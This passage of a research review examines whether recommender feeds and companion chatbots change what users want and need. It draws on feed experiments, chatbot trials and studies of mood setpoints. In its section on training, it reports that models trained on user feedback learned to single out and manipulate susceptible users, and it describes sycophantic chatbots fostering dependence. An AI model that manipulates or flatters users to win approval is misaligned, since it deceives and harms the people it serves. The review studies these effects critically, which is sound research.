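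Quitting may also fail to protect someone whose friends keep clicking. In a sequel, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) let each person's opinion respond to the opinions of the people they know. With the same weights as before, the opinion of a person who never clicks still moves from −1 to −0.39 if all their friends' opinions have settled at 0.375.

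These simulations show what would follow if people changed in the assumed way, but don't establish that people do. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh chose their main settings to make the results easy to see. With those settings, a single click moves a firm opponent by 1.1 on a scale with a range of 2, which would be 0.55 on the scale Liu and colleagues used. The slanted recommendations that Liu and colleagues tested moved opinions by at most about a tenth of that, although they were compared with balanced recommendations rather than with no recommendations.

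### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace consenting Facebook and Instagram users' usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

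Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. The three-month experiment included 23,377 users. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%. None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another).

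Although people saw fewer like-minded posts, they became more likely to react to each one. If their taste for these posts had adapted to the smaller supply, we might expect them to become less likely to react. The remaining posts may have been unusually appealing, so this doesn't prove that people's tastes stayed the same. But a system that used the reaction rate to measure wanting would have estimated that the taste had grown.

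Other changes to a feed have shifted attitudes a little. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to alter people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Each of the 9,386 participants had either an unaltered feed or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations. They also reduced the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth.

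Stray and colleagues compare this result with a 2025 experiment on X, in which Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy. After ten days, seeing fewer of these posts reduced the same gap by 2.1 points. So a feed can affect how people feel about others within days, at least when researchers target the content most likely to matter. But Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, and neither result shows that people's needs changed.

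### Turning an algorithm on and off

Most of these experiments took something away from people who had been using the platform for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both removing the algorithmic feed and introducing it. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered these posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed.

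Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. This is probably because the algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists and showed far fewer posts from news organisations. Turning it off changed these views by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither change significantly affected party loyalty, hostility between parties or subjective wellbeing.

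Gauthier and colleagues argue that the effect persists because people start following accounts they discover through the algorithm. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had then gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would still have been 60% higher than for people who had never switched.

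But nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off, so it doesn't show that turning it off fails to undo the effect of turning it on. The people who turned it on had previously chosen the chronological feed, and the people who turned it off had mostly kept X's default. Perhaps the algorithm had never changed the second group's views, so there was nothing to undo. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded characteristics and still found the difference, but they acknowledge that the groups could differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

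If the asymmetry is real, the drift model leaves out something important. In the model, a system with a bias of 5 raises someone's need from 50 to 56 in seven weeks. If someone whose need has settled at 70 leaves the system and gets exactly what they need elsewhere, their need also changes by 6 in seven weeks, falling to 64. On X, the change after turning the algorithm on was about seven times the change after turning it off, and the change after turning it off wasn't a reliable reversal. In a model that fitted this, influence would have to fade more slowly than it builds up, or leave some lasting record outside the person.

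A list of followed accounts is such a record. A user may keep seeing certain posts because they never cleaned up the list, even though their wants haven't changed. Researchers could test this by resetting the lists for some users but not others. A companion app raises a similar problem, since its saved memories and scheduled check-ins could keep someone's use high even if their need had fallen.

### Habits and needs

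None of these feed experiments measures *a* in the drift model, the rate at which someone's need adjusts to what they get. The nearest evidence is in *Digital Addiction*. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) temporarily paid people to use social media less. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit that builds with repetition. When given a way to limit their own screen time, people used it to cut back substantially, so their ordinary use was more than they wanted.

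The drift model shows what such an experiment could reveal. Suppose someone who needs 50 units and gets 50 accepts a payment to take only 40 for three weeks. With a = 0.2 and k = 0.05, their need falls to about 45.4. If they then take as much as they need, they are still taking only about 46 three weeks later. If a were zero, they would go back to taking 50 as soon as the payments stopped. How far below 50 their use is just after the payments end mainly indicates a, and how quickly it recovers indicates k.

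However, a lasting change in use can have causes other than a change in need. Someone may delete an app to earn the payment and not bother to reinstall it, or may take up a hobby in the free time. To conclude that need had changed, researchers would also have to show that people felt as well using social media less as they had using it more. The result also covers only social media, and company or reassurance from an assistant could be more habit-forming than social media or less.

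### Why short trials can miss slow drift

A precise null result rules out a large effect during the trial, but it is little evidence against an effect that builds up over years. Suppose a system with a bias of 5 serves two people who both start with a need of 50. The first has the usual values of a and k. The second has values a tenth as large, so their need eventually rises by the same 20 units but takes ten times as long. The table shows how far each person's need has risen over time.

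| Length of trial | Rise with a = 0.2, k = 0.05 | Rise with a = 0.02, k = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 7 weeks | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 months | 9.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 14.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 19.9 | 8.1 |
| No time limit | 20 | 20 |

If the standard deviation of people's needs is 20 units, a trial that can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations can rule out a rise of 2.4 units. After three months, the needs of people like the second one would have risen by only 1.3 units, so the trial would find no effect, even though their needs were on course to rise by a full standard deviation.

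Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't capture the effects of earlier Facebook use or effects that accumulate over years, and they call for longer experiments and experiments with new users. They found that people who had joined Facebook long ago responded to a reduction in like-minded content no differently from recent members. That is some evidence against a slow build-up, but it doesn't show what years of use had already done to people. The researchers chose to reduce like-minded content for ethical reasons, and they warn that increasing it might have a larger effect.

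Stray and colleagues are more confident that six months was long enough, because users seem to adjust to platform changes within about three months. This is a reasonable argument about how much people use a platform, but deeper changes could take longer. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X experiment's researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment lasting several weeks. Needs could also be slow to change.

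Trials can also miss effects that spread between people. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that people with a chronological feed still saw posts that others had found through the algorithm and shared. If an algorithm changes what everyone posts, it affects both groups in a trial, so comparing them won't reveal the change. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) analyses the system as a whole and finds that a chronological feed would consistently make debate less segregated, though this effect doesn't appear in individual users' attitudes.

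None of this is evidence that slow drift happens. Every short trial could miss it, which makes the hypothesis easy to protect from criticism, so people who believe in large effects should say how long a trial would have to run before a null result changed their minds. With the usual values of a and k, a six-month trial would capture almost three-quarters of the eventual rise, but with values a tenth as large, even a two-year trial would capture less than half.

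### What would settle the matter

A company could create a comparison group, known as a holdout group, by withholding its system from randomly chosen new users for a year or more. It should measure everyone's needs at the start and at intervals afterward. After a year, it should also take the system away from some of those who have it, to see whether their needs change back.

The next table shows what the drift model predicts for the users who lose the system after a year. The predictions assume that these users start at 50, that the system's readings are 5 units too high, and that the users get exactly as much as they need from elsewhere once the system is gone.

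| Values of a and k | Need after a year with the system | Need six months after losing it |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 (no habituation) | 50 | 50 |
| a = 0.2, k = 0.05 | 68.6 | 54.9 |
| a = 0.02, k = 0.005 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| a = 0.2, k = 0 | 102 | 102 |

A company that measured needs only at the end could barely distinguish the second row from the third. The system changed people in the second row greatly and they mostly recovered, while it changed people in the third row a little and they hardly recovered. These cases call for different precautions, because a period without the system would help people in the second row much more.

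The holdout group would also have to go without close substitutes, but people without one companion app could easily install another, as some of Kalra's users switched apps. Researchers could assign whole groups of friends or whole towns to the same condition to reduce users' influence on non-users. They would then need many groups, since people in the same town have a lot in common.

Keeping people in a long trial is difficult. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. They found no sign that dropping out had biased their results, but in a trial of a companion app, the people who left might be the ones the app had changed most or helped least. Such a trial should therefore keep surveying people after they stop using the app.

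Independent researchers can do parts of this without a company's help, as the experiments on X show, but they have less control. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' reports of which feed they had used, and X could have changed its algorithm during the experiment without telling them. A company can avoid both problems and can also start with people who have never used its product. It would have to commit to publishing the results before knowing whether they showed that its product raised people's needs.

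## Do chatbots change what people need?

Nobody appears to have run a holdout trial of that kind with a companion chatbot. But several teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbots for five days to four weeks, then asked about loneliness, attachment and plans for future use. These trials are closer to the imaginary assistant than the feed experiments are, because they involve company and reassurance. However, most of their questions concern what people want, and a user can come to want more reassurance without needing more.

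### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but they can diverge. For example, a smoker may come to crave cigarettes more while enjoying them less. In severe cases, such as drug addiction, people keep pursuing something that harms them. In milder cases, such as heavy phone use, the activity takes time away from sleep, exercise or friends.

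Needing something is different from wanting it or asking for it. Suppose a user who asked for reassurance four times a day now asks seven times. The increase alone doesn't show whether they need more reassurance or only want more. Suppose the assistant then goes back to providing it four times a day. If the user misses the extra exchanges for a few days and then feels as well as they did originally, they had only come to want more. If they sleep badly and worry for months, they had probably come to need more.

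Request counts mostly measure wanting, while ratings collected after each conversation mostly measure liking. If wanting exceeds need, request counts overstate the need, which is one way the bias b in the drift model could arise.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes. They multiplied the vector by a number λ, which ranged from −1 (coldest) to 1 (friendliest). The friendlier versions joked, described feelings and experiences as if they had them, and expressed interest in a relationship with the user. A check with 297 people confirmed that perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily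 with λ and that the replies stayed coherent.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

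At first, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendlier versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19. People judged the two about equally helpful throughout.

By contrast, people who used the friendlier versions for a month scored higher on measures of wanting. Their separation distress, meaning how sad they felt each week when the conversations ended, averaged 6.04 points higher. This distress rose over the month for everyone, but faster with the friendlier versions. At the end of the month, people who had used those versions also scored 5.83 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. Among people who had only one conversation, friendliness had no detectable effect on this intention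 a month later.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting and liking had begun to separate. The trends support this, but the friendlier versions were still more engaging at the end, so people were not left wanting something they disliked. Most of the rise in separation distress also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may be ordinary sadness at an ending rather than part of a steady build-up.

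The friendlier versions had no discernible effect on psychosocial health. The estimated difference in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) was zero, with a range from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health (loneliness and social connection) was 0.04, with a range from −0.02 to 0.10. People's mood improved by 2.53 points more immediately after friendlier conversations than after colder ones, but this benefit faded over the month.

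Some of the trial's best-known results rest on random assignment and others do not:

| Result | Groups compared | Causal evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in engagingness shrinks from 11 points to 4 | Friendlier and colder versions | Yes |
| Separation distress 6.04 points higher | Friendlier and colder versions | Yes |
| Intention to seek AI companionship 5.83 points higher | Friendlier and colder versions | Yes |
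| No discernible difference in psychosocial health | Friendlier and colder versions | Yes |
| Emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower | Personal and political conversations | Yes |
| Odds of choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot twice as high | A month of use and a single conversation | No |
| People with more separation distress plan more AI companionship | Participants with one another | No |

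The comparison between a month of use and a single conversation is not causal because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. This limits the evidence on wellbeing, because everyone in the main trial used a chatbot. Compared with the single-conversation group, people who discussed politics for a month had slightly better emotional health, and people who discussed personal matters had about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations may have kept people from benefiting from something else, without harming them directly.

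Averages can hide people who respond badly. In individual trends, 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, and 13.8% liked it more without wanting it more. For every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more person wanted it more while liking it less. When the friendlier version also came with personal conversations, it was one more for every 11. These trends cover four weeks in a general population and are far from enough to diagnose dependence.

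Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate friendliness, around λ = 0.5, and people liked the friendliest version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 leading models and estimated that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to λ = 0.28. Ordinary assistants were therefore already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment. A rule against extreme friendliness would still allow that setting, and a company that toned down a very effusive companion might make its users more attached.

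### Do people come back for more?

If using a chatbot makes people need it more, they should use it more when they can. The evidence for this is weak. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships. In a survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents had kept using Replika for at least a few days, while 62% had kept playing the word games.

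Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day and hardly changed over the four weeks. People could talk for longer, so their use might have risen if they had come to want more of it. But most did little more than the study required, so this is a weak test of whether their appetite grew.

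Some participants used the chatbot much more, up to nearly 28 minutes a day. Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. Guingrich and Graziano describe these associations as small. Participants also chose how long to talk, so these are correlations. Someone whose month was going badly might have turned to the chatbot more, which would produce the same figures.

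In a March 2025 paper, Fang and colleagues randomised the type of chatbot and the topic. They report that, for a given amount of use, voice chatbot users were less lonely and less dependent than text chatbot users. But voice also led people to talk for longer, and comparing only people with similar amounts of use undoes some of the balance that random assignment created. A later paper, *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), says the study found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The voice result is therefore a poor basis for design decisions.

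The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed people who had already chosen to use an AI companion. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the platform most intensively at the start tended to use it intensively a year later, and had also come to use it more for companionship. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using it.

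Sustained chatbot use was associated with lower wellbeing, mostly because heavier users spent less time with people in person. Zhang and colleagues call this displacement, but they measured in-person time and later chatbot use in the same survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbot replaced friends or whether people who had lost touch with friends turned to the chatbot. How much people used Character.AI at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later.

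Users of AI companions also report a benefit. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who talked to AI for social purposes. Those with closer relationships to their AI were much more likely to feel cared for and connected, though closeness was only weakly related to general loneliness. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it can't show whether the closeness or the feelings came first. Satisfaction also doesn't show how much someone needs, since a person whose need has grown can feel just as satisfied as before.

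### Whom people turn to

Chatbots can quickly change whom people say they would confide in. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people described an emotional experience in a five-minute text conversation with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The researchers assigned partners at random, so the conversation caused the difference.

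Shi and colleagues also analysed the 28-day ChatGPT trial. The share of participants who would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both). The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned personal topics and barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so only the difference between the topic groups is causal.

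Much of this change could be learning. People who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected. Those who had originally asked for a human rated the AI's support as highly as people who chose AI from the start had expected to rate it. They may have discovered something they would have liked all along. Learning explains the falling preference for humans less well. People could choose both, so finding out that an AI is a good listener gave them no reason to stop choosing friends.

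A five-day trial at Google DeepMind found a similar shift. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot every day. People came to feel closer to the chatbot whether or not it had personal information about them. Those whose chatbot had no such information, or remembered their earlier conversations, became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but those whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand did not. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use AI, so it can't show that the chatbots caused this change, but the differences between versions suggest that design can affect it.

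In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people who discussed their health, careers or relationships with an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice, but that doing so did not improve their wellbeing. Following advice shows trust, which people can have without coming to need an adviser.

### Flattery and the people nearby

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict and more trusting of the AI. *Position* cites this as evidence that flattery makes people dependent, but trusting a chatbot more is different from coping less well without it.

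*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a change in need. In the longest of its five studies, 1,364 people in the United States either used no chatbot or discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The chatbot users had 12 conversations over three weeks. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family.

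They also became less satisfied with their social lives. Their average satisfaction with real-world interactions was 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot, although both groups spent about the same time with others. If the same amount of company now satisfies people less, they may need more company, or better company, to feel as they did before.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that an effortless feeling of being understood raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The users with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points instead of 0.56, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. A friend can seem worse by comparison without the user needing anything more from that friend. The group without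 a chatbot did not take the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction, so the result shows the effect of flattery compared with neutrality. The researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so other teams need to repeat the result.

In the same trial, flattery did not significantly affect people's general mood, their intellectual humility or how well they felt other people understood them. The effects it did have were not concentrated among people with few social ties.

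Offering a choice of chatbot did little to protect people. In another of the five studies, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Training on what people like today

Companies train chatbots partly on such choices. Usually, people compare two replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. The comparison takes seconds, but a change in someone's needs might take months to appear. *Position* calls this a credit-assignment problem: when a good or bad result arrives long after the conversations that caused it, it is hard to tell which replies to reinforce, so training relies on whatever signal is immediate and plentiful.

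In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to earn approval through manipulation. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

Researchers have since run the trials with real people, but they did not test this danger. Kirk and Ibrahim and their colleagues gave people chatbots with a fixed style and did not train the chatbots on participants' reactions. Guingrich and Graziano found that psychologically vulnerable people reported no larger social effects from Replika than others did. That is reassuring about that version of Replika, but a system trained on its users' approval might learn to treat vulnerable people differently.

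Real products have also shown signs of the problem. *Position* notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering, and that users complained again when a model seemed cold. Both complaints are evidence of what people like and want, so a company that responded to both would still not know what its users need.

Google researchers call the general problem "alignment myopia". *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that ratings collected during or just after a conversation capture immediate benefits but miss cumulative effects. For example, a user who is comforted by a chatbot feels relief at once and can reward it with a high rating. But if the user turns to the chatbot whenever they are upset, the habit might gradually change their usual emotional state and their ability to calm themselves. They might become less able to tolerate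 a disagreement or a friend's slow reply. No single rating would show this change, because each conversation would still bring relief.

Denton and colleagues acknowledge that the effects could go in either direction, and that companion chatbots may reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have moderate social networks. They also say that training is only one of the causes. Their paper reviews existing research and does not measure anyone's emotional baseline, so the claim that chatbots shift that baseline remains a plausible hypothesis.

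The claim about ratings has better support. A company that compared the versions in Kirk's trial after one session would have seen nearly three times the advantage for friendliness that remained at session 20. But the friendlier versions still scored 4 points higher at that point, so waiting four weeks to collect ratings would not have changed the company's choice. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the colder versions would have caught up at around session 31, in the seventh week. Training on later ratings would reduce the error, but those ratings would still leave out separation distress, so a company that cares about dependence has to measure it separately.

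Developers have started to measure some of these effects. OpenAI staff helped run the 28-day trial, which tracked loneliness and emotional dependence, and Google DeepMind's trial measured how comfortable people were seeking advice from other humans. Anthropic has studied how people ask its Claude models for personal guidance, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite that work as evidence that sycophancy is most common in relationship advice. None of this research shows that a company trains its models to improve such outcomes. Denton and colleagues, who work at one of the largest developers, still describe current training as relying heavily on short-term preferences.

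### Changed wanting or changed need?

The trials give fairly good evidence that chatbots can change what people want. People randomly assigned to a friendlier model had a stronger wish for future AI companionship, and people randomly assigned to personal conversations were more likely to choose AI for personal matters. Most of the effects are small, and most are based on what people say they would do.

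The evidence that chatbots change need is much weaker. Guingrich and Graziano asked about this most directly. People rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that they wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now". After a week, the Replika group averaged 1.95 and the word-game group 1.46. The difference was nearly the same after two weeks, but by day 21 the groups no longer differed. A rise that disappears during use fits the drift model poorly, because in that model a need raised by a system keeps rising or levels off while the person keeps using it.

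The question also combines wanting with needing, and leaves unclear whose company people had in mind. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the answers as a greater desire to connect with other people. If they are right, the chatbot may have encouraged some users to see their friends. An assistant that interpreted the same answers as demand for its own company would have offered users more time with it.

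The absence of harm to wellbeing also does not show that people's needs stayed the same. Someone whose need has risen will not run short while they still have the chatbot, so they could score well on a questionnaire at the end of the month. The shortage would appear only in the months after they lost the chatbot, and these trials did not cover those months in enough detail to detect it. Sadness in the last week of use is not enough to show that a need has risen, because people can miss something badly and be fine a month later.

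A system that learns its target from users has to do so before this evidence is available, and the signal it learns from may determine which way the target drifts. Over the four weeks of Kirk's study, people's ratings of the friendlier chatbots fell while their distress at parting from them rose. The same person would get less company from a system that treated falling ratings as a sign of too much, and more from one that treated growing distress as a sign of too little.

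When users start to want more than they need, giving them more could increase what they need. For example, if a user wants one more reassuring exchange a day than they need, and the system always provides it, they may get used to it and come to need it.

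## Can a person's normal level of wellbeing move, and can it be measured?

A user who has got used to extra reassurance might go back to needing their old amount once it stops, or might settle at a new level. In the drift model, which of these happens depends on the pull k. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the related question of whether people's usual mood returns to the same level after their lives change. If it always did, k would be large for mood, and no system could move a person's usual mood far or for long.

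### From the treadmill to a protected mood

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued that people stop noticing that their lives have become better or worse, just as they stop noticing a smell. On this "hedonic treadmill", people keep chasing happiness but keep returning to a neutral mood. A 1978 study by Brickman and two colleagues seemed to confirm this. It found that lottery winners were no happier than other people, and that people with paraplegia were not much less happy.

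Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) re-examined those figures in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* and calculated that the people with spinal injuries were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which most psychologists would consider a large gap. The original study couldn't show that anyone had returned to an earlier level of happiness, because nobody had measured the winners before their win or the injured people before their accident.

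The psychologist Robert Cummins proposed that the mind defends a mood setpoint much as the body defends its temperature. Mauro (2026) describes the theory in *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being*. This mood is a constant background feeling that isn't about anything in particular. Cummins's team measured it by how happy, contented and excited people felt, and these three feelings accounted for 64% of the variation in people's overall wellbeing. Cummins argued, on evolutionary grounds, that the mood works best at about 70 to 80 points out of 100. In homeostatic theories like this one, severe or prolonged stress can weaken the defence, so that people recover slowly or only partly.

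If people's mood stays near 75 whatever happens, the score is a poor guide to what they need, even though 75 might look like a natural target for a wellbeing system.

### How far the level moves

Diener and colleagues accept that people adapt, but they revise the hedonic treadmill theory in five ways. Most people's usual mood is above neutral, and 80% of respondents in one international survey said they were very or quite happy. The usual level differs between people, partly for genetic reasons. One person can have several levels, because enjoyment, distress and life satisfaction sometimes move in different directions. These levels can change, and people differ in how much they adapt to the same event.

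An Australian study that questioned the same people repeatedly suggests that a person's normal level of distress is more fixed than their normal level of life satisfaction or pleasant feelings. If each person had a fixed level with only short-lived ups and downs, measurements eight years apart would correlate about as strongly as measurements two years apart. For distress they did, with a correlation of 0.44 after two years and 0.48 after eight. For life satisfaction the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.43, and for pleasant feelings it fell from 0.37 to 0.23.

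Most people in a 17-year German panel stayed near their original level of life satisfaction, but 24% had a significantly different level in the last five years than in the first five. About 9% had moved by roughly two standard deviations or more.

Panel data can also show how long the effects of a particular event last. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) uses twenty years of the German data to compare people's satisfaction before and after six kinds of event. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) estimates how far people's mental wellbeing recovers after they become disabled.

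| Event | Early effect | Later effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Satisfaction rises | Back to the earlier level fairly quickly, on average | Diener and colleagues |
| Death of a spouse | Large fall | Recovery takes about eight years and is not quite complete | Diener and colleagues |
| Death of a spouse | Large fall | Mostly gone after two years | Clark and colleagues |
| Unemployment (men who stay unemployed) | 0.76 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10 | 0.52 points lower after five years or more | Clark and colleagues |
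| Total disability | 1.20 standard deviations lower | Very little recovery over about seven years | Diener and colleagues |
| Disability, by severity | Wellbeing falls | About 30% to 50% of the fall disappears | Oswald and Powdthavee |

The two entries for the death of a spouse come from the same German panel, so at least some of the disagreement must come from the statistical methods. The analyses also disagree about divorce, with Clark and colleagues finding full adaptation and the earlier work finding lasting harm. The evidence of a lasting effect is most consistent for unemployment.

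Averages also hide large differences between people. After marriage, people's changes in satisfaction varied almost as much as their starting levels. Some people stayed above their old level for years and others stayed below it, so the two groups cancelled out in the average.

Clark and colleagues also found that satisfaction often changes before the event. Men who would lose their jobs within a year were already 0.27 points less satisfied, and a smaller effect appeared up to four years ahead. If people tend to install a companion app when their lives are getting worse, a baseline taken at sign-up will be too low.

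The speed of recovery depends on the measure too. Greyling and Rossouw (2024), in *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, estimated national happiness in ten countries from the wording of tweets. It fell after the first pandemic lockdowns and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and recovered within two to three weeks each time. For individuals, *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* reports that feelings recover faster than life satisfaction after the death of a spouse or child. A system that tracked daily mood might therefore record a bereaved user as recovered while they were still much less satisfied with their life than before.

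### Held away from a setpoint, or given a new one

A long fall in satisfaction doesn't prove that a setpoint has moved. A room with an open window can stay cold at the same thermostat setting, then warm up once the window is closed. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025) found a similar pattern among more than 3,500 older Europeans in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* People whose disability was temporary returned, on average, to their earlier wellbeing. People whose disability persisted recovered much less, perhaps because the disability was still lowering their wellbeing.

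Unemployment is better evidence that a setpoint can move. Diener and colleagues note that its effect on wellbeing seems to last even after people find new work, and that the reason is unclear.

Set-point theory may also fit some people better than others. *Resilience of self-reported life satisfaction* (Kubiszewski, Zakariyya and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 12,643 people in Australia who had answered at least eight annual surveys. It measured how much each person's satisfaction, rated from 0 to 10, varied from year to year. Among people averaging 6.5 or more, who made up 91% of the sample, the typical standard deviation was 0.87. It was 1.54 for those averaging between 4.5 and 6.4, and 1.96 for the 1% with lower averages. Average satisfaction, personality, income and age together explained about 35% of the differences in stability.

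Kubiszewski and colleagues conclude that set-point theory applies more to people who are already satisfied. But these people's scores may be steadier partly because they go through fewer disruptive events. *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* describes a theory in which low satisfaction makes events such as job loss and divorce more likely. Either way, a company that tested a wellbeing system mostly on contented users could underestimate how much an unhappy user's level moves.

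### Why full adaptation can be a warning

People who recover from a lasting change may do so because their needs have changed. Suppose someone in the drift model needs 50 units of companionship and has 50, until a friend moves abroad and the amount falls permanently to 40. At first they are 10 units short, but their need then falls to 42, leaving them 2 units short. If satisfaction falls in proportion to the shortfall, they regain four-fifths of the satisfaction they lost. A panel study would show that they had almost recovered, although they did so by coming to need less companionship.

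In general, the share of the loss that disappears is

f = a/(a + k)

The total drift caused by a biased reading is the bias times a/k, which equals f/(1 − f). The share that people adapt to a lasting change therefore indicates how far a biased system could move them:

| Share of the loss that disappears | a/k | Eventual drift from a bias of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 80% | 4 | 20 |
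| 95% | 19 | 95 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

On this reading, Oswald and Powdthavee's estimate of 30% to 50% adaptation to disability would imply modest drift, and full adaptation would mean there was no pull at all. If people's mood recovers because their needs follow what they get, those needs are very easy to change, even though the repeated recovery of mood on the treadmill makes people look hard to change.

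These figures don't apply directly to companionship or reassurance. People also recover by learning new skills or finding other sources of what they lost, and they can do either without changing how much they need.

### The clearest case of a moved setpoint

Drug dependence provides the best evidence that supplying something can move a setpoint. In *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*, the neuroscientist George Koob (2013) sets out the theory that addiction is a case of allostasis, in which the setpoints themselves shift.

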